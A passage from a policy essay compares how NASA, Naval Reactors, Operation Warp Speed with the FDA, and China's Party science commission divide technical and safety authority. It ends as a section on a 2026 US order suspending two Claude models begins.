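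Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. A rule that sends every serious objection to the top would have put the engineers' warning in front of Aldrich. It would have helped less if the people at the top had also learned to treat erosion as routine. In that case they would have needed an outside reviewer who did not see it that way. Slater and Pomeroy (2024), in a paper also called *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, argue that single causes such as the normalisation of deviance explain too little, and they map the whole hierarchy of NASA and its contractors instead.

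### What changed before Columbia

The Rogers Commission wanted a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA and independence from its programmes. NASA created a headquarters safety office in July 1986, but its head did not get that authority. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that safety offices at the field centres still received most of their money from activities they were supposed to oversee. It recommended central funding, which NASA did not adopt.

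In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The damaged wing let in hot gas as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven. Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme held all authority and responsibility for "schedule, cost, manifest, safety, technical requirements, and waivers". Managers could therefore make their own jobs easier by waiving a requirement that threatened a launch date or budget. NASA's list of critical items contained 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

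NASA nominally had many safety staff, but its programmes bought safety services from the centres, so the experts depended for their jobs on the people they were checking. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented his centre, the shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office at different points in the process. In one pre-launch review he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. His reviews in these roles should not be counted as independent opinions, because they came from the same person.

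NASA told the board that any employee could call a safety time-out to stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board found that managers sometimes disregarded these time-outs and that staff seldom used the hazard-reporting system. A right to stop work has little effect unless people expect managers to listen.

During Columbia's flight, a team of engineers asked for photographs of the wing. Managers refused because nobody had shown that the foam had endangered the shuttle. As in 1986, the engineers who were worried had to prove the danger, and they could not do so without the photographs.

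The engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than anything the model was designed for. Neither managers nor safety staff consulted Boeing's more experienced specialists in California. The engineers' initial briefing took 40 minutes, and the managers in charge of the mission spent three minutes on the subject. Engineers shared their worries in emails to each other, but those emails never reached the managers in charge.

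Outside review had also been unreliable. In 1996 the advisory panel that Congress had created after the Apollo fire examined NASA's new operating contract, which shifted much safety work to a private company. The panel concluded that the contract had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later another team warned that cost-cutting was weakening the shuttle programme's ability to manage risk.

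### The proposed technical authority

The board proposed taking the power to grant waivers away from the programme and giving it solely to an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which would set the technical standards for the whole shuttle. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, run the hazard-reporting systems, analyse trends, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

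These powers address specific failures in the two accidents. Had the authority existed, Mulloy could not have waived the O-ring constraint six times without persuading someone outside his project, and the booster project could not have kept erosion out of the anomaly system by calling it something else. The authority's engineers would also have seen foam strikes as a trend across many flights.

One of the board's models was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that verifies launches for the US Air Force and faces no cost or schedule pressure. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches the corporation verified, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Independent verification probably explains part of the difference, but this comparison cannot show how much, because Air Force and commercial launches may also have differed in their rockets and budgets.

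Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to complete 15 of them before the shuttle flew again. According to BTW Media, NASA changed how its mission managers worked and created independent engineering capacity. An outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15. When Discovery flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off a different part of the tank. NASA paused flights again to redesign the tank.

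Before the next launch, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety formally recommended against flying because foam might still come loose. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight succeeded, though one success does not prove Griffin right. He knew about the objections when he made the decision, and everyone knew it was his, whereas in 1986 the top officials had not known about the objections and it had not been clear to everyone who was responsible for the decision.

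### Naval Reactors

Hyman Rickover, a naval officer, built up the Navy's reactor programme and ran it for more than 30 years, working for both the Navy and the civilian atomic energy agency. He retired on 31 January 1982, aged 82. An executive order that took effect the next day preserved his arrangements for his successors.

Under Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982), one person directs the naval nuclear propulsion programme in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The director must have a technical background and experience in the field, and is responsible for the reactors' research, design, construction, testing, operating procedures, maintenance and final disposal. The director also writes and enforces the safety standards, supervises training, and takes part in selecting the people who operate the reactors.

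The director serves for eight years and has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called eight years a minimum term, but the order lets the two Secretaries end or extend it if they agree. The order therefore concentrates technical authority in one person, whom neither Secretary can remove alone.

Under the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), the order stays in force until Congress passes a law changing it, so a President cannot revoke it alone. The U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* gives one official the responsibility, authority and accountability for all of the office's functions, so that official could not blame a separate safety department after an accident.

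The leaders of Naval Reactors also insist on hearing minority opinions. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, they expect managers to examine it critically themselves. Reinartz, by contrast, took silence as agreement at the end of the 1986 teleconference. Contractors must put their recommendations in formal written reports after peer review. Since 1996 the programme had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people, while the board found that NASA was not using its past accidents to train new engineers or managers.

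### How good the record is

The board counted no reactor accidents in more than 5,500 reactor-years and 127 million miles. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, that record puts the rate below about one in 1,800 reactor-years, with 95% confidence. The shuttle had two fatal accidents in its first 113 flights, or about one in 57. Reactor-years and spaceflights are different units, so comparing the two rates does not show how much better the Navy's management was.

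The Navy's figure also leaves out nuclear submarines lost in ways other than a reactor accident. USS Thresher sank in 1963 and USS Scorpion in 1968. Investigators thought that a pipe in Thresher had probably burst and that its reactor had then shut down, leaving the submarine without enough power to surface. After Thresher, the Navy set up a separate programme called SUBSAFE to prevent flooding. Its managers cannot change a safety requirement without approval from both the body responsible for the requirement and the body that checks compliance.

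Rickover's long tenure is the most obvious objection to this kind of authority. His allies in Congress helped keep him in office well past the normal retirement age, which made him hard for his Navy superiors to control. An eight-year term reduces that problem but does not remove it, because the two Secretaries can extend the term.

Critics can also point to slow technical change. In the 1950s the Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in the submarine Seawolf, then replaced it with one cooled by pressurised water, the type it has relied on since. Sticking to one type makes training and maintenance easier and lets each new design draw on decades of experience. But it also gives up the parallel development that protected the Manhattan Project from a wrong choice. It is hard to know whether the Navy missed a better reactor, because it did not develop the alternatives for long enough.

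### Why concentration had different results

The board's main explanation was that Naval Reactors keeps safety decisions away from managers who answer for cost and schedule. The fleet decides where ships go, but it has to operate their reactors within limits that Naval Reactors sets. An admiral who needs a submarine at sea cannot waive those limits. At NASA, the shuttle programme needed to launch and also had the authority to waive safety requirements.

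Naval Reactors only partly separates technical authority from responsibility for cost, because Executive Order 12344 also puts its director in charge of buying reactors and overseeing the programme's finances. The board proposed an authority for NASA that would have been more independent of money and deadlines than Naval Reactors is, so the Navy's record is only indirect evidence for the proposal.

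The long term in office probably helps as well. A director who approves a risky design is likely to still be in the job when its faults appear, and has to deal with everything from crew training to disposal. Like Naval Reactors, the AEC was responsible for both promotion and safety, but it was trying to persuade private companies to invest in reactors, and bad news about safety threatened that effort. The Navy already wanted nuclear submarines, and its own sailors had to live beside the reactors.

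Naval Reactors also had an easier task in one respect, because it ran many similar reactors for years at a time. Its staff could learn from minor faults before one became a disaster. The shuttle had made few flights and was still experimental, although NASA managed it like routine transport. Adopting Rickover's rules would not have given NASA the thousands of reactor-years of operating experience that Naval Reactors had.

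The board chose Naval Reactors as a model because of its good record, so the example may make strong technical directors look safer than they generally are. A fair test would include programmes where an equally powerful director made a serious mistake. At Naval Reactors such a mistake could spread through the fleet, because one office approves every design. Few outsiders could notice the mistake, because much of the technology is secret and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license the Navy's reactors.

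## Operation Warp Speed and the Food and Drug Administration

In 2020 the US government set up Operation Warp Speed, which divided responsibility differently from Naval Reactors. A small team worked to get Covid-19 vaccines into production quickly, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, decided whether anyone could use them. Admirers of the programme now want to copy it for other technologies, as in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025).

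President Trump announced the programme on 15 May 2020. It aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed's successes, limitations and lessons* (2021) reports that Moncef Slaoui, the programme's scientific head, called the President's promise of a vaccine by the end of the year credible, but that critics scoffed because nobody had ever taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in under four years.

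On 11 December, 210 days after the announcement, the FDA authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, and a week later it authorised Moderna's. By the end of the month the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

### Who ran it

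Slaoui had spent 30 years in the pharmaceutical industry. General Gustave Perna, an Army logistics specialist, ran operations alongside him. Perna (2021) described the programme to the Senate as a collaboration between the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense. Both men answered to the two departments' secretaries. Before taking the job, Slaoui asked whether anyone would interfere and whether he would have full authority, and he accepted after getting the answer he wanted.

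Warp Speed officials had powers similar to those Groves had used. By December 2020 they had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, which obliged suppliers to serve vaccine makers first. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and the State Department expedited visas for technicians. Officials awarded about $8.8 billion of the programme's money through "other transaction agreements", whose terms they could negotiate project by project. These agreements are exempt from most procurement rules, which makes them quick to sign but removes some standard protections for the taxpayer.

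### Six candidates, three methods

Every candidate used one of three methods to teach the immune system to recognise the spike protein on the surface of the virus. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce the spike. Viral-vector vaccines deliver the instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the spike itself. Only the protein method already had a long record in licensed vaccines.

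In an article quoted by gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*, Slaoui and his colleague Matthew Hepburn described a plan to back two candidates on each of four vaccine platforms. The programme eventually announced six candidates on three platforms. Backing several platforms protected the programme from a wrong guess about which method would work, as parallel development paths had done for the bomb programme.

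Spreading the candidates over several platforms mattered more than the number of candidates. Suppose each platform has a 50% chance of failing, and each candidate on a sound platform has a 30% chance of failing for its own reasons. Six candidates on one platform all fail with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3⁶, or just over 50%. With two candidates on each of three platforms, both candidates on a given platform fail with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.545, so all six fail with probability 0.545³, or about 16%.

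*Covid-19 Vaccine Trials* (2022) lists what the government promised each developer, and GAO reports how far each had progressed by the end of January 2021.

| Developer | Method | Federal funding | Progress by end of January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion, for doses only | Emergency authorisation |
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.48 billion | Emergency authorisation |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.46 billion | Large-scale trial |
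| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | Large-scale trial |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.67 billion | Large-scale trial |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $2.1 billion | Large-scale trial not yet begun |

The first two vaccines authorised both used mRNA, which no licensed vaccine had used before. A cautious director with money for only one method might well have chosen protein, which took the longest to produce an authorised vaccine.

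### Which steps went faster

Vaccine developers normally finish one stage before paying for the next. Two companies told GAO they work this way partly to limit financial risk, since the later trials are the most expensive. Warp Speed and its purchase contracts moved much of that risk to the government, so the companies could overlap the stages. One company said it would normally spend six months reviewing mid-stage data before starting a large trial, but this time it took three weeks. At least half of the developers began testing on people before completing certain animal studies. They relied on results from earlier vaccines of the same type or ran the studies alongside the trials.

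The companies also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. If a trial had failed, they would have thrown the doses away.

In the approval model, a false approval at the factory wasted money, but a false approval by the FDA could have injured millions of healthy people. Warp Speed used a permissive rule for factory decisions and left the strict rule for FDA decisions in place. Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe* reports that Slaoui made a similar distinction between the steps the programme could accelerate and those it should not. GAO concluded that development generally followed traditional practice, with some adaptations. Every company gathered initial safety data from a small group before starting a large trial.

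### Who could say no

A company that wants to test a vaccine on people must first notify the FDA, and the trial can begin if the agency does not object within 30 days. But the company cannot release the vaccine without the FDA's explicit permission.

In a large vaccine trial, about half the volunteers receive a placebo, and neither the volunteers nor the company's trial staff know who received the vaccine. An independent data and safety monitoring board has access to that information. It compares infections in the two groups at points fixed in advance and can recommend stopping the trial if the vaccine appears harmful or ineffective. The FDA can also halt a trial. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September 2020 after a volunteer fell ill, and the FDA did not let the American trial resume until late October.

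The law allows the FDA to authorise a product in an emergency if there is no adequate approved alternative and it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For vaccines the agency asked for much more, including at least 50% effectiveness and clear evidence from a large trial. It also consulted its vaccine advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who meet in public and vote on applications, though the FDA can ignore the vote.

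This approval was not fully separate from Warp Speed. The FDA is part of the health department, so Alex Azar, the secretary who shared responsibility for Warp Speed, also oversaw the regulator. Congress gave the power of emergency authorisation to the secretary, who delegates it to the FDA. Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner at the time, later said that the government should seriously consider making the agency independent of the department, because others could reverse its scientific decisions.

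### The fight over two months

In the summer of 2020 the FDA decided that a company should follow its trial volunteers for a median of two months after their last dose before seeking authorisation. According to BioPharma Dive, the agency's vaccine chief, Peter Marks, explained that most of the side effects it feared, such as the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome, would probably have appeared by then. FDA officials told the manufacturers about the requirement informally and drafted written guidance.

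The rule required half the volunteers to reach two months after their second dose, which made a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November practically impossible. Pfizer and Moderna had both started their large trials on 27 July, with doses three or four weeks apart, so even Pfizer's first volunteer could not reach that point until mid-October.

The fullest account of what followed comes from the Democratic majority staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Its language is partisan, but much of its evidence comes from an interview with Hahn, a Trump appointee, and from officials' own messages.

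The FDA sent the draft to the health department and the White House in September, hoping to publish it on the 23rd. Officials at both objected to the two-month requirement. Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, reportedly told Hahn by telephone that the White House would not sign off, and that evening Trump called the guidance "a political move" that he might not approve. Hahn refused to change the draft, arguing that the press would report any change and that public confidence in the vaccines would fall further. By 29 September Marks was complaining to him that the uncertainty was doing more harm than a decision either way would.

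On 6 October the FDA bypassed the White House by publishing its advice to manufacturers, including the recommended two months of follow-up, in an appendix to the briefing papers due out for its advisory committee. Hahn warned the White House but did not ask permission. Meadows called later that day to say that the guidance now had approval. According to KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020), two unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had simply completed its review. Their account is hard to believe, because Trump called the guidance "another political hit job" in a tweet the same day.

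The disputed guidance was not binding. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) states on its first page that companies may take another approach if it satisfies the law, and the agency could have rejected a weak application without any guidance. But once the standard was public, anyone could see if the FDA later accepted less.

The advisory committee had no veto, but it needed briefing papers, which the FDA could use to publish its new standard. According to FDA (2020), the committee's independent experts broadly agreed on 22 October that the FDA should not go below that standard, and some thought two months was too short. The White House had objected for the opposite reason, that the standard was too strict.

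The FDA had been much weaker earlier in the year. In March it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump was promoting, and in June it withdrew the authorisation because the drug did not work against Covid-19 and might be dangerous. In August, a day before the Republican convention, it authorised treatment with blood plasma from recovered patients, and Hahn had to apologise for exaggerating the benefits. The FDA's legal powers were the same in all three cases. With the vaccines, though, it had chosen its standard before anyone knew the results. Nine manufacturers had also publicly promised not to apply until a large trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective, so the White House would have had trouble finding a company willing to apply early.

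Pfizer reported on 9 November that its vaccine worked and applied on 20 November, once it had the safety data. On that schedule the two-month rule delayed the application by at most 11 days, although a looser rule might have led Pfizer to examine its results sooner. The FDA then took three weeks to decide. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA did.

Hahn told Meadows on the evening of 10 December, after the advisory committee had met, that the FDA had decided to go ahead. The next day Meadows phoned Hahn to demand that the agency move faster and, according to press reports, threatened his job. The threat can hardly have changed a decision already made, but it probably brought the paperwork forward by hours. Complaints about political pressure continued under President Biden. The House Oversight Committee's *Wenstrup Investigates FDA’s Rushed Approval of the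 COVID-19 Vaccine* describes a Republican inquiry into whether the FDA rushed full approval of Pfizer's vaccine in 2021 to support vaccine mandates.

### The Baltimore factory

Nine days after announcing Warp Speed, the government awarded Emergent BioSolutions a $628 million contract to support production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, shows that many people already knew the plant was in poor shape. In April 2020 BARDA, the health department's biomedical agency, had found "failure of quality systems" there. FDA inspectors had found untrained staff and inadequate separation between areas. Both vaccine companies found more faults in June, and that month the FDA told Emergent that it was not ready for commercial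 production.

In July the government added $30 million to the contract, and Emergent started making AstraZeneca's vaccine before it had fixed the faults. Batches were soon contaminated with microbes. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, Emergent employees took warning tags off two containers. They put the tags back that evening.

On 5 March Johnson & Johnson got an abnormal test result from one batch, which later testing traced to contamination with AstraZeneca's vaccine. Emergent told the health department three weeks later. Production stopped in April. A total of 525 million doses had been destroyed or marked for destruction by August 2022, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022).

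At least four organisations had used their authority to review the plant and had found serious faults. But BARDA's department was also paying for the plant and needed the doses, and the vaccine companies had few other factories they could use. Marks admitted that the FDA had assumed an experienced manufacturer would cope, and said "Shame on us". In the model's terms, the reviewers detected the bad step, but it went ahead because nobody with the power to stop it was willing to accept the delay.

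The FDA's final check did work. The agency had to clear doses made at Bayview before anyone could use them, and no contaminated ones reached the public, according to the New York Times summary in KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*. The error wasted money, as well as vaccine that other countries badly needed. Warp Speed had agreed to risk this kind of loss, though hardly on this scale.

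### Where the speed came from

Much of the work came before the programme. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew that the spike protein was the right target. Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the first American trial began in March, two months before Trump announced the programme. All six companies told GAO that earlier experience with their platforms helped with key steps. One could draw on more than ten previous animal safety studies.

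High infection rates also sped up the vaccine trials, because a trial has to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. Suppose 15,000 people receive a placebo and the trial needs 150 infections among them. If 1% of them fall ill each month, the trial reaches that number in one month, but at 0.1% it takes ten. The American trials were faster partly because the country had failed to contain the virus, which no management reform could reproduce.

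Pfizer provides the best test of how much federal direction mattered. It accepted no federal money to develop its vaccine, although its partner BioNTech received some from the German government. The US government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorised them. Pfizer still finished first, which suggests that a guaranteed customer can be enough for a company that can pay for its own trials and factories.

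The programme fell well short on production. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, about ten times the number produced. By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to supply by the end of March. GAO found shortages of factory space, materials and trained staff, which priority ratings could ease but not eliminate.

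Moderna's vaccine is the strongest evidence that Operation Warp Speed made a difference. The company had never brought a product to market, and federal money paid for its large trial and much of its manufacturing. The FDA authorised its vaccine only a week after that of Pfizer, one of the world's biggest drug companies. Without Warp Speed, Moderna's authorisation would probably have come months later, and the United States would have started 2021 with one vaccine instead of two.

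## China's Party-led science and technology commission

In March 2023 China set up the Central Science and Technology Commission to direct its whole science and technology policy. The commission is permanent, whereas Operation Warp Speed was a temporary team with a single goal. It is part of the Communist Party, not the government, and answers to the Party's Central Committee. Its tasks include choosing major research projects, coordinating national laboratories, and integrating civilian with military research, according to the founding document, *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

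The Commission replaced four "leading groups", committees of senior officials. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) reports that leading groups mostly coordinate, but the Commission can make policy and issue documents in its own name. The State Council, China's cabinet, had overseen most of this work, but after the reform the Party set the strategy.

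### What the science ministry lost

The Ministry of Science and Technology moved closer to the top leadership by becoming the Commission's office, but it lost much of its day-to-day authority. Responsibility for agricultural and medical research went to the agriculture and health authorities. The industry ministry took over 169 high-tech zones that produced about 13% of China's economic output in 2020. The science ministry also gave up four agencies that assess research proposals and manage grants. The largest had a budget of 13.3 billion yuan (about $2 billion) in 2022.

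The reform concentrated authority over strategy while spreading authority over individual projects, which Chinese commentators called separating "athletes from referees". A 2018 reform had attempted the same separation, but ministry officials apparently kept steering money towards their favourite projects. The US Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission for a similar reason. The Chinese version may work less well. Naughton and colleagues expect agriculture and health officials to have even stronger incentives to interfere with research in their own fields.

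The Commission's first meeting went unreported, as the South China Morning Post's *Mystery around China’s new science and tech body a sign of secrecy* noted. Naughton and colleagues had predicted that Xi Jinping, China's leader, would chair the Commission. In June 2024 state media revealed that the chair was Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier who trained as an engineer and had been Xi's chief of staff. Ding still held the post in January 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026).

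Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, pieced together some of the Commission's work from announcements by ministries and local governments. It seems to meet quarterly, and at least some ministries have seats. It has approved a national project on deep underground exploration and mining, rules for central funding of local research, and plans for innovation zones in Beijing and Shanghai. Goodrich found almost no public references linking the Commission to AI or semiconductors. He is nearly certain that it deals with both in private, but outsiders cannot check this. They also do not know its full membership or whether it has ever rejected a major proposal.

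### From the bomb to the "new whole-nation system"

China first used a Party commission this way in 1962, after its split with the Soviet Union. Premier Zhou Enlai led a special commission that coordinated 26 ministries and 900 other organisations to build nuclear weapons and missiles. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. The Chinese call this programme "two bombs, one satellite". Naughton and colleagues describe two later revivals, after Western sanctions in 1989 and after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They count the 2023 Commission as the fourth body of this kind.

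The Chinese call this method the whole-nation system, a term they also use for training Olympic athletes. The state gathers scarce experts and equipment and subordinates everyone to one national goal. The method worked for a few military projects, which relied heavily on absorbing and copying foreign technology. Unlike the Americans in 1942, China's bomb designers also knew that an atomic bomb was possible.

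The Party adopted a "new" whole-nation system as an official objective in 2019. Under it, the government names a target, often a product that foreign sanctions could cut off. It makes a lead organisation, usually a state company or research institute, responsible for the target and assembles a consortium around it. Researchers earn rewards for meeting technical targets rather than for publishing papers. Officials may also publish a technical problem and invite anyone to propose a solution.

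One consortium develops gallium nitride devices, which handle high-frequency radio signals. A state electronics group leads the consortium's 21 members, and only two of the 11 companies involved are private. Details of most consortia are classified, so outsiders cannot work out how often they fail.

Some Chinese scholars want to limit the system's scope. Li Zhe, a scholar at a science policy research academy, considers it generally unsuitable for commercial competition and open-ended basic research. Yang Hongshan of Renmin University gave AI applications as an example of a field where companies were already active and the state should protect their initiative.

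### Who decides what in AI

No single Chinese office approves every step in AI development.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| National research priorities and major state projects | The Commission, with the science ministry as its office |
| Large scientific facilities and national data policy | The planning ministry and its data agency |
| Industrial policy and high-tech zones | The industry ministry |
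| Starting a privately funded training run | The developer |
| Releasing a generative AI service to the Chinese public | The Cyberspace Administration |
| Transferring advanced AI technology abroad | The commerce ministry, under draft rules |

Even within the Party, the Commission shares its authority. Asia Society notes that a separate reform commission, which Xi directs himself, has discussed research policy, while another commission handles the military use of civilian technology. The planning ministry also has authority, as well as money. The Wire China reports that it announced a 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) guidance fund for technology investment.

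The Cyberspace Administration has the clearest power to block an AI product. It began as an administrative office but can now issue and enforce rules (NPC Observer, 2023). Measures in force since August 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. This registration is legally a filing but works much like a licence.

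National guidance from 2024 sets pass marks for the assessment. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, so a model that refused everything would fail. The Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

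Most of the risks on the official list concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore start a large training run, or use the resulting model internally, without this approval. OpenAI's managers have similar freedom in the United States.

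Local governments add money and computing power. In January 2026 Xi warned provinces against reckless spending on AI, after earlier construction had left data centres with idle capacity, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). When dozens of governments can each fund a project, one that some reject can still be approved by another, so bad projects are more likely to be funded.

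### The directives of 2026

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, mentions AI more than 50 times and includes an "AI+" programme to spread it across the economy, according to a Ukrainian technology news site. Xinhua reported in *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026) that Ding called in July for using the new whole-nation system to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies during the plan period.

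Later directives came from several other bodies. On 21 October the Party and the State Council jointly called for "diversified technical routes" in AI, an approach that resembles the Manhattan Project's parallel development paths. The National Law Review's *China Issues Opinions on Promoting the Deep Integration of Technological Innovation* (2026) notes that such documents set policy direction but are not directly binding. According to Rai's *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (2026), the State Council's office also asked for employment-risk assessments of some AI projects. Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026) reported that in November the data agency gave the public ten days to comment on draft data rules for AI.

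The biggest proposed change is a set of export controls on 23 AI technologies, which the commerce and science ministries put forward on 16 October. The controls would ban exports of some systems, including AI with powerful cyberattack capabilities, Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Companies would need a licence to transfer the weights or source code of leading models. A model would count as leading if it was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

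ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counted four Chinese models above the parameter limit and none above the computing limit. Companies had to start registering such exports immediately, before the rules were final. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the process within a week, according to a state-media account cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). That is fast, but state media had an interest in reassuring foreign customers, and two companies are a small sample.

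The state had already shown that it could reverse a private decision. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. The planning ministry then led a security review that undid the deal. The draft rules would let officials block a similar sale before it went through, even if the company had moved abroad.

### The Big Fund

China's chip programme gives better evidence of how the system finds mistakes, because some of its failures became public. In September 2014 the government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, to reduce the country's dependence on imported semiconductors. It bought stakes in chip companies instead of giving them grants. The first phase raised about 139 billion yuan, mostly from the finance ministry and state-owned organisations, and a second in 2019 raised about 204 billion.

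In July 2022 the Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection announced that it was investigating Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, and Lu Jun, the former head of the company that managed its investments. Investigations of several colleagues followed. Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, was also under investigation. His group had been the fund's partner in the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption.

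The inspectors announced these cases almost eight years after the fund began. They have not said publicly what first alerted them, so outsiders cannot tell how long the misconduct went unnoticed. Creditors had seen signs of trouble at Tsinghua Unigroup much earlier, when it defaulted on a bond in November 2020, but a default shows that a company has borrowed too much, not that its chairman is corrupt.

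Discipline inspectors are also better placed to find bribes than bad engineering. An honest manager can back a chip design that will never work without giving inspectors a reason to investigate. Hongxin, a chipmaker in Wuhan, planned to invest 128 billion yuan with support from a local government. It ran out of money in 2020 without producing a commercial chip. The planning ministry responded that whoever had supported a failed project should be held responsible, but this does not help officials recognise projects that are likely to fail.

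The authorities replaced the fund's leaders and in May 2024 launched a third phase with 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two combined. Six large state banks supplied about a third of the money, and the fund later divided much of it between two management companies. This gave more institutions a reason to watch the investments, but they all belonged to the state and may share its assumptions about which companies deserve support.

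The fund backed SMIC, which, despite American export controls, made the advanced processor in a Huawei phone released in August 2023. Corruption therefore did not stop the programme from producing useful technology, but too little public information exists to show how much more the same money could have achieved without it.

### Party direction or competing firms

Nothing public shows that China has merged its AI developers into a single project, though some Americans argue that the United States must centralise its own AI development to beat China. China's leading models come from rival companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot AI is a start-up and Alibaba is an internet company. A science ministry official put the number of Chinese AI companies at more than 6,200 in 2025, according to UDN's *AI大浪潮 大陸科技部官員：強化關鍵共性技術研發攻關* (2026).

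ChinaTalk attributes much of these companies' progress to openness. Publishing their models' weights has cost them revenue, but it has won them users around the world and helped them compete with American laboratories. It also lets rivals study and build on successful designs. China therefore gets some of the protection of parallel development without a director choosing which approaches to pursue.

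The case for Party direction is stronger in semiconductors. Naughton and colleagues distinguish between research that seeks new knowledge, which is hard to plan, and mastering technology a rival already has. Chipmaking is mostly the second kind. Officials know what a working product looks like, and private investors may be unwilling to fund a factory for years before it makes a profit.

Chinese model developers depend on the state's investment in chips. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the proposed export threshold, and says China is short of computing power. If state investment produces enough good chips, Party direction will deserve part of the credit for later models, even if private companies design them. So far, the evidence favours competition as the main explanation for progress in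 the models themselves.

The export rules could weaken that competition. The draft exempts technology that is already public and provides automatic licences for open-source exports, so companies may be able to keep publishing their weights. But officials would decide how automatically to grant those licences, and a laboratory that expected a refusal might withhold the weights of its best model.

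## The June 2026 order that suspended two Claude models

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce forced two of Anthropic's models off the market three days after their release. It did so even though the United States, unlike China, had no law requiring companies to register a generative AI service before offering it to the public.

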